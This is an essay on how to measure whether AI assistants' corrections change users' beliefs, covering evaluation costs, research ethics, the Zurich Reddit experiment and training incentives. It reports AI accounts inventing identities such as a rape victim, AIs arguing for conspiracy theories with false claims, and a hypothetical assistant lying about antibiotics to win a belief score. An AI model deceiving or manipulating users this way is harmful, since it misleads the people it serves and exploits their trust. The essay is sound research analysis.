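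The results differed by subject. With investments, the version told to manipulate was more likely to strengthen people's existing views, but not to reverse them or to get people to invest their bonus. With supplements, it reversed more people's views than the other version or the cards did. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether the techniques explain these differences.

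Akbulut and colleagues also found that participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. A single count of manipulative techniques would therefore combine techniques associated with more persuasion and techniques associated with less.

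These correlations don't show which techniques work. The model may have turned to guilt or fear because someone was already resisting. The researchers also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, and they describe this analysis as exploratory.

Before release, developers can measure a model's behaviour more reliably than its effects on people. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers need to measure both, because the two were not related strongly enough to predict the effects from the behaviour.

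The features of a good correction may be more closely related to its effect than the features of manipulation are to its effect. In the *Just the facts* experiment, conversations about conspiracy theories reduced belief in every version except the one without counterevidence. Graders can check the text for counterevidence. Grading a response on whether it gives a specific reason to doubt the false belief therefore has better support than grading it on whether it is convincing.

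### When text scores are enough

A correction can't work unless the assistant makes it. For a group of mistaken users, leaving aside mistaken objections:

average effect = share who receive a correct objection × average effect on those who receive one

Graders can estimate the share from the text, but measuring the effect requires people. This hypothetical table shows when the share alone gives the right answer:

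| | Receive a correct objection | Effect on those who receive it | Average effect on all mistaken users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40% | 12 points | 4.8 points |
| Assistant B | 80% | 10 points | 8.0 points |
| Assistant C | 96% | 10 points | 9.6 points |
| Assistant D | 94% | 13 points | 12.2 points |

A text-only evaluation would correctly rank Assistant B above Assistant A. It would also rank Assistant C above Assistant D, which is wrong because Assistant D makes almost as many objections and they are more effective.

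The typical difference that O'Keefe and Hoeken found between message designs would be about 5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points. If Assistant A's objections were 5 points more effective than Assistant B's, A's average effect would still be 6 points, compared with 8 for B, because B objects more often. Text scores are therefore a good guide as long as some assistants object far more often than others. They become less useful as assistants improve, because once every assistant objects to nearly every serious mistake, most of the remaining differences are in how people respond.

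### Reading the user's next message

Developers can also look at what users write after an objection. This costs little more than scoring the response. It also involves people who have a real decision to make and aren't trying to please a researcher. The woman with the cold might reply in several ways:

| Her next message | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| "Good point" | She accepts the argument | She is being polite or wants to end the conversation |
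| "I was wrong before" | She has changed her mind | She means only part of what she believed |
| "I'll leave them in the cupboard" | She intends to follow the advice | She may think differently when her throat hurts at midnight |
| "I didn't take them" | She followed the advice | She felt better and no longer wanted them |
| Nothing | Very little | She was convinced, annoyed or interrupted |

"Good point" is weaker evidence of a changed belief than "I was wrong before", because people can admire an argument without being persuaded by it. A grader that counts both as success would overestimate how often corrections work. Graders would also need to recognise sarcasm.

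Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, show how much real conversations can reveal and how much they leave out. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for signs that a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values, which they call *disempowerment potential*. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

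The researchers mainly measured the potential for harm because they often couldn't tell from transcripts what users value or do. Some users provided this information themselves. Some had adopted and acted on a conspiracy theory the AI had endorsed. Others had sent personal messages the AI had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

Privacy restrictions limited the team to one conversation at a time. If someone regretted a message a week later and said so in a new conversation, the researchers could not connect the two. Most people probably never report back, so the team can't tell from the cases it found how common such harm is. A search for successful corrections would have the same problem, because it would miss a user who threw the pills away without saying so.

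Users who don't reply create the same uncertainty as attrition. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 correct objections, 300 users reply, and 150 of them accept the objection. Half of the replies are positive, but the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the silent users agreed, to 85%, if all of them did. Users who disagree may be more likely to reply than those who agree, or less likely if they leave in irritation.

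User ratings can't replace reading the replies. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users may approve of a response because it is what they wanted to hear.

Developers could learn more from users' next messages by randomly assigning users to different versions of an assistant. If more people write that they have changed their minds after using one version, its wording is a likely cause. But that version might instead have made people who changed their minds more willing to say so. A friendlier assistant could receive more polite agreement while changing fewer beliefs. To find out whether beliefs changed, researchers would have to ask a sample of users directly, including those who said nothing.

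### What studies with people cost

The formula used earlier for treatment failure compares two rates. To compare two averages, such as belief ratings, with the same 80% chance of a significant result, a study needs about:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 15.7 is twice the earlier 7.84, because both groups contribute random error to the comparison.

Detecting a *d* of 0.2 takes about 392 people per group. If two good assistants differ by 2 points on a belief scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, *d* is 0.08 and the study needs about 2,450 people per group. If researchers also measure the belief beforehand, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, they can multiply that number by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, which reduces it to about 1,250. If they expect a quarter of participants to miss the follow-up, they need to recruit about 1,670 per group. The extra recruits make up for the lost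 precision but not for any bias that attrition causes.

Prices vary, but suppose participants earn $12 an hour and the company that recruits them charges a third of that on top, for a total of $16 an hour. A 20-minute session then costs $5.33 per person, and a 5-minute follow-up costs $1.33.

| Difference to detect | *d* | People per group | With an earlier rating | Recruits per group if a quarter drop out | Cost for two groups |
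|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 points, such as a correction compared with an unrelated chat | 0.5 | 63 | 32 | 43 | $540 |
| 5 points, such as two ways of wording an objection | 0.2 | 392 | 200 | 267 | $3,400 |
| 2 points, such as two good assistants | 0.08 | 2,450 | 1,250 | 1,670 | $21,100 |

Suppose a model grades the same conversations. Developers charge for *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If the grader reads 4,000 tokens per conversation at $3 per million and writes 300 at $15 per million, each grade costs about 1.7 cents. Grading all 3,340 conversations from the last row would cost about $55, so the study with people costs nearly 400 times as much.

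The actual gap is probably wider, because a study with people also takes researchers' time and requires ethical review. A four-week follow-up alone could take longer than a developer is willing to delay a release. Grading also has costs, such as the human annotations needed to check the grader, but developers can spread these over many releases.

Still, the table shows that some studies with people are inexpensive. Finding out whether a correction works at all costs a few hundred dollars, and comparing two wordings whose effects differ by a typical amount costs a few thousand. Studies become expensive when they have to distinguish between assistants that are almost equally effective, and a developer may reasonably decide that detecting a 2-point difference isn't worth the money. It might be worth it if the false belief leads people to stop taking a necessary medicine.

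Researchers can also save money by having each person talk with both assistants, about a different mistaken belief with each. If people's changes on the two beliefs have a correlation of 0.3, the 2-point comparison needs about 875 people who complete both conversations instead of 2,500 who complete one, which reduces the number of conversations from 2,500 to about 1,750. The first correction may affect how people respond to the second, so researchers should vary the order of the assistants and check whether it matters.

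### Text scores for every release, people at intervals

Given these costs, a developer could use text scores for routine tests and run studies with people to check that the scores still reflect changes in what people believe and do. For every release, the developer could run the assistant on a fixed set of conversations in which some users are mistaken and others are right. Graders would record how often it objects correctly, how often it objects by mistake, whether it gives specific counterevidence, and whether it withdraws a correct objection after the user complains. They should report these separately, since a combined score could hide an increase in mistaken objections.

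A release that does badly on these measures doesn't need a study with people, because the developer already knows that it fails to object or gives false information. No evidence about its persuasiveness would make that acceptable.

Less often, perhaps once or twice a year, researchers would measure belief change in people who hold the mistaken beliefs in question, to find out whether versions with higher text scores have larger effects. O'Keefe's argument implies that they should compare versions rather than individuals, and they would need many versions. With about 20, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, or somewhat less after allowing for error in the estimated effects. With 200 people per version, the study would cost about $21,300 at the prices above, without a follow-up. That is about as much as comparing two assistants that differ by 2 points, but the results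 would help the developer interpret every later text score.

The versions need to differ widely. If all 20 are recent releases with high scores, the scores may vary so little that even a useful score seems to predict nothing. Researchers could include older releases and versions that leave out the counterevidence or put the objection in the last sentence.

Researchers also have to decide whether measuring belief is enough. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* reviews 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The differences between messages were very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, which supports measuring beliefs in the regular checks. The AI petition experiments found no such match, but they compared far fewer messages. A developer could therefore measure action less often than belief, starting with advice where mistakes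 are most dangerous.

One check wouldn't cover every use of an assistant. In the manipulation experiments, effects in one subject poorly predicted effects in another. Differences were significant in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. A text score that predicts how British users respond to medical corrections may not predict how Indian users respond to financial ones, so a developer would need to repeat the check in the countries and subjects where errors would do the most harm.

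Researchers should check earlier if, for example, text scores rise sharply after the developer trains an assistant against the same rubric, or users start to argue more even though the scores have not changed. If they find that a version with better scores no longer changes more beliefs, they should revise the rubric.

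## Ethics of testing corrections on people

Regularly testing corrections on people would involve hundreds or thousands of participants who hold false beliefs. Researchers have to decide early on whether to recruit people who already hold a false belief or to plant one in participants and then correct it.

### Existing and planted beliefs

*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes an experiment in which researchers told participants that the study was about analytical thinking. They then planted a belief by giving participants a page and a half of invented evidence, including case studies of two firefighters, that linked firefighters' attitude to risk with success in the job. Later, they revealed that they had made the evidence up.

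Planting a false belief lets researchers control when and from what source people get it, and leave a randomly chosen group without it. They can then test whether a correction returns people to what they would have believed if they had never met the false claim, which they can't do with beliefs people already hold. But a belief planted ten minutes ago isn't supported by people's friends or memories. The woman with the cold remembers the pills seeming to work, so a correction that removes a planted belief might fail with her.

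Planting a false belief also means that researchers cause the error. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares such research to medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Those trials are acceptable only if no other method can answer the question, the dose is as low as possible, and researchers limit the risk to third parties. By the first condition, researchers shouldn't plant the belief that antibiotics cure colds, because they can study the many people who already hold it. The equivalent of a low dose would be a false belief that few people will ever act on, such as one about firefighters.

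A study can affect people outside it, because participants talk to their families and post online. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, report an expanded version of the experiments in which an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories. They wanted to know whether the conversations changed what people would share, but considered it unethical to have anyone publish a conspiracy theory, so they asked participants for mock posts instead.

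Recruiting people with existing beliefs avoids most of these harms, though an argument about a cherished belief can be upsetting. Some deception remains because measuring appropriate reliance also requires cases where the assistant objects to something true, which may mislead people who were right. Researchers can limit the harm by choosing topics where being misled has few consequences, as Recchia and colleagues did with an invented language, and by using simulated users for the most dangerous errors.

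Researchers can also give people the right answers afterwards. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) did this for a quiz in which a human or an AI tried to influence the answers. The study couldn't do this for questions about future events, because nobody knew the answers yet.

### Consent

People can consent only if they know what they are agreeing to, but this knowledge may change how they respond. Most researchers compromise by withholding one fact. In their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative AI, participants learned only at the end of the session that the AI had a hidden incentive. Participants in both studies had knowingly agreed to take part in research.

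Researchers may overestimate how much disclosure would distort their results. In the *Just the facts* experiment, the AI reduced belief even when participants knew it was meant to change their minds.

Consent also has to include the freedom to leave. A bonus for completing every session, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues offered, reduces attrition, but an upset participant who quits loses money. Paying for each session separately would make leaving easier but would lead to more missing data.

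US regulations allow an ethics board to waive consent altogether under four conditions, which Sen and colleagues set out:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
- Where appropriate, researchers inform participants afterwards.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich experimented on users of r/changemyview without their consent. People on this Reddit forum post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

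*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments by 33 of the AI accounts. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one through a tournament. In one version of the experiment, a model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history so that the reply could appeal to them. That model's instructions, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that these users had given informed consent.

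The AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 42.9% of the comments. The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, report in *META* (2025) that it posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

The researchers argued that the subject was important, that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, and that a team member had checked every comment for harm. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), they also claimed that "an unaware setting was necessary" because the targets of a real influence campaign would not know about it either.

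The moderators replied that their rules banned undisclosed AI and that they would have refused permission. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. They saw harm to the community as well as to individuals. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University made the same point in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asking whether members would still trust that they were talking to people.

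The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in advance. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

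The university's position changed. Replying to the moderators' complaint, it said that the risks were minimal, the insights were important, and the lead researcher had received a formal warning. It later told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that this researcher had left before the study began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. They eventually apologised and decided not to publish, so their preliminary finding that AI was three to six times as successful as people at changing views may never be properly reviewed.

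The study doesn't appear to meet the conditions for waiving consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that posing as a trauma therapist probably disqualified the study as low-risk research. Checking the text of the comments for harm couldn't show how a survivor of abuse would react to an invented survivor.

The researchers' best argument is that secrecy was necessary. This is somewhat persuasive for a study of covert propaganda, but they could have told the moderators about the experiment while keeping it secret from participants. Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administrators, whom researchers would ask before studying pupils. The argument is much less persuasive for research on pushback, because people who use an AI assistant already know that it is an AI.

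### Leaving a control group uncorrected

A control group raises a different problem, because researchers know that its members are mistaken and don't tell them. Withholding a correction is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps. Penda's shadow mode withheld alerts from half of the officers, but the evidence that the alerts were useful came from comparing that half with the other.

Not knowing whether a correction works is a weaker reason to withhold it when the danger of the mistake is well understood. Researchers may not know whether an assistant can persuade people to keep taking a blood thinner, but they know that stopping it can cause a stroke. They shouldn't leave any participant uncorrected for the sake of a cleaner comparison.

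For less dangerous beliefs, researchers can use a *delayed correction*, in which the control group receives the correction after the last measurement. They can estimate the harm from the delay beforehand. Suppose 200 people with leftover antibiotics wait four weeks for the correction. If 10% of them catch a cold and 30% of those take the pills, six people will take them needlessly. If the correction would have stopped half of them, the delay causes three unnecessary courses of antibiotics. Measuring durability over 12 weeks would cause about nine, because the control group would have to wait longer.

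The delay can be very short if researchers only want to measure the immediate effect. The control group can rate the belief again, and researchers can correct it minutes later. Costello and colleagues left out a neutral control group because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. That saves participants from an uninformative conversation, but it is risky in a long study because a control group's belief can also fall, as it had by the follow-up in the antisemitism experiment.

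When even a short delay in correcting people is too dangerous, researchers can correct everyone and randomly assign only the wording. This shows which version works better, but not how much better either is than no correction. Any long study also needs a rule for emergencies. If someone in the control group says she is about to stop taking a necessary medicine, the researchers should correct her at once but still count her in the control group in the analysis, because moving her to the other group would undo the random assignment.

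### Debriefing

*Debriefing* means telling participants afterwards what the study was about and which information was false. It is itself a correction, so its timing affects what researchers can measure.

Suppose researchers plant a false belief, have an assistant correct it, and want to know whether the correction lasts four weeks. If they debrief people on the first day, the later rating will reflect both the assistant's correction and the debriefing. If they wait, anyone the assistant failed to convince will remain misled until the follow-up. Debriefing only those people on the first day would make the assistant's failures look like successes four weeks later. Delaying a debriefing is therefore acceptable only when the planted belief is harmless.

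This conflict mostly disappears when a study corrects beliefs that participants already hold. An honest correction and an honest debriefing contain the same information, so only the control group has to wait for it.

The conspiracy experiments required debriefing to correct the most, because the AI had argued for the theories. Costello and colleagues gave everyone who heard these arguments a two-stage debriefing. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim.

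In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points, then fell by 19.2 points after the debriefing, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points after the debriefing, ending 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the AI argued for the theory and dropped to 10% after the debriefing.

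These results are encouraging but incomplete. Participants gave their last rating right after the researchers told them the AI had misled them, so the answer the researchers wanted was obvious. Nobody checked whether the belief had returned a month later. And although the average rating ended below its starting point, some participants may still have been more convinced than before the study.

The debriefing also missed some false claims. In the first experiment, where the researchers had permitted the AI to lie, an automated fact-check rated 11.8% of its claims against the theories as false. In the first three experiments, only people who had heard arguments for a theory received the corrective conversation, so others may have left with a more accurate belief but a false reason for it. In the fourth experiment, both groups received the corrective conversation, and the fall in belief among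 those who had heard arguments against their theory persisted afterward.

Other research offers some evidence that the effects of debriefing can last. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them fake stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs and memories about the stories had declined, and small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. Forgetting may explain part of this decline. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* warns that evidence on debriefing is still scant, even though US ethics boards require debriefing. Researchers who plan to mislead people should therefore test their debriefing on a small group first and follow up with that group later.

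### Experiments on ordinary users

Instead of recruiting participants, a developer could randomly assign its users to versions of an assistant that object more or less firmly, and track what happens. This has the same advantages as reading users' next messages, and the developer would have enough users to detect small differences.

Defenders of testing can add that a developer has to choose some version of a correction anyway. If the developer may give all users the gentle version or all users the firm one, it seems odd to forbid giving each version to half of them to learn which is better. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls the tendency to object only to the comparison the *A/B illusion*.

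This argument works only if both versions would be acceptable for everyone. It could justify comparing two clear warnings about leftover antibiotics, but not removing the warning for half of the users. It also applies only to the random assignment, not to the surveillance needed to find out what people did.

The amount of surveillance needed depends on the outcome being measured. To compare how often users accept an objection in their next message, a developer needs only a count for each version. To measure whether a correction's effect lasts, it has to link each person's conversations over several weeks, which privacy restrictions prevented Sharma and colleagues from doing. To measure whether the correction benefited the person, it might need medical records.

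The Zurich experiment shows how easily this kind of research turns into profiling. The researchers said they used only broad characteristics and protected privacy, but The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that this account doesn't fully match their registered plan. The canton's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo she was concerned about possible violations of the law.

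People may also object to mild interventions. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed how much positive content some users saw in their News Feed, to test whether this affected what they posted. The effect was small, but the experiment drew heavy criticism, and the company later admitted that it had handled it badly.

A reasonable compromise is to compare acceptable wordings among all users with simple counts, and to follow individuals only if they have agreed. Volunteers may differ from other users, for example by being more open to correction, so the results might not apply to everyone. Both kinds of study should exclude children and people in a crisis. An independent board should review the plans, because a developer that experiments on its own product is both the researcher and the authority that would normally give permission. The Zurich case suggests that the board's decisions should be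 binding.

### Would rewarding belief change train persuasion?

A study that treats participants well could still do harm through how developers use its results. Once a developer can measure belief change, it may train an assistant to produce more of it. Training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, so if pressure changes beliefs as effectively as evidence does, the assistant will learn to apply pressure.

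The first step of this objection is plausible. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used conversations from one experiment to train models to be more persuasive, then tested the training in another. Developers can also make a model more persuasive without retraining it, by generating many replies and keeping the one most likely to persuade. The Zurich team did this, and many of the selected replies contained invented identities. The researchers had also told at least some of the models to disregard ethics, so this doesn't prove that the selection favoured invented identities.

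The claim about pressure has less support. In the *Just the facts* experiment, an AI that tried to persuade people without counterevidence had no significant effect, and in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, asking the AI to use manipulative techniques didn't make it reliably more persuasive. But the objection doesn't depend on guilt or fear, because people in the conspiracy experiments also responded to invented evidence, which people usually can't check during a conversation. Training an assistant on belief change could therefore teach it to make things up.

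One reply is to use a truth-signed score, which counts against the assistant when it moves people away from the truth. This penalises an AI that argues for a conspiracy theory, but not one that uses bad methods to argue for the truth. For example, an assistant might tell a woman with a cold that leftover amoxicillin will probably kill her. If she believes this, she may well not take the pills, and a score based on whether she thinks they would cure her cold would reward the assistant for lying.

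Developers can also include cases in which the user is right and the assistant objects by mistake. An assistant that pushes everyone equally hard will then lose points for its mistaken objections. The trouble is that it may gain more than it loses. Suppose 90% of an assistant's objections are correct. A gentle version moves people 20 points towards its view and a pushy version moves them 30, whether or not the objection is correct. Their average gains are:

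gentle: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points

pushy: 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 30 = 24 points

The pushy version scores higher, and would as long as more than half of its objections were correct. If the developer counts movement away from the truth nine times as heavily, both versions score zero. With the same weighting, a version that moves people 20 points when it is right but only 5 when it is wrong would score 18 − 4.5 = 13.5. Heavy penalties therefore favour an assistant that gives reasons people can check. But they also favour an assistant that never persuades anyone over one that is slightly too pushy.

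Third, developers could restrict the methods by rejecting any response that contains a false claim, an invented identity or false urgency, however well it works. This would catch the lie about amoxicillin, but not misleading selections of true facts like those in the conspiracy experiments. Frightening someone is also hard to distinguish from warning them, because an honest account of a serious danger may do both.

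The most cautious policy is to keep outcomes out of training and use them only for audits, like the regular checks on text scores. This removes the direct reward for pressuring people. But if a company audits 20 versions and releases whichever changes the most beliefs, it is still selecting for persuasion, only more slowly. It could avoid this by deciding in advance what counts as a failure, such as many users misunderstanding the objection, and not ranking the versions that pass, but it would then learn less about which version helps people most.

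### When someone understands and declines

None of these replies deals with a person who understands a correction and has good reason not to follow it. Suppose a 78-year-old man tells an assistant that he plans to stop his blood pressure tablets because he feels fine and thinks they no longer do anything. The assistant correctly replies that they reduce his risk of a stroke. He accepts this, but says the tablets make him too dizzy to go for walks, and he would rather keep walking and take the higher risk. The assistant might suggest asking his doctor about a different tablet, but the decision is his.

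A belief score would count this conversation as a success and a follow-through score would count it as a failure. To describe it properly, researchers need to measure his understanding and his action separately:

| | Keeps taking the tablets | Stops taking them |
|---|---|---|
| Can explain the risk | Informed acceptance | Informed refusal |
| Cannot explain the risk | Compliance without understanding | The correction did not work |

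Everyone in the first column gets full marks on a follow-through score, including a man who keeps taking the tablets only because the assistant scared him. A man who weighed the risk against his walks and didn't follow through gets none. Training an assistant on that score would teach it to keep pressing the second man after he had understood.

Researchers could ask people to explain the correction in their own words and say why they did or didn't follow it. Raters who don't know which assistant each person used could then judge whether the person understood it. They should be more cautious about judging whether a reason is good enough, since they might just disagree with the person's priorities. Some people will also repeat the explanation correctly without having taken it seriously, and raters can't always tell.

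If developers score informed refusal the same as informed acceptance, an assistant gains nothing by overriding a person's decision. But it also gains nothing by explaining the risk vividly enough for the person to weigh it properly. Developers could check for this in audits by comparing refusal rates after different explanations. If refusals are much more common after one explanation, researchers should read people's reasons before deciding that it needs to be more persuasive.
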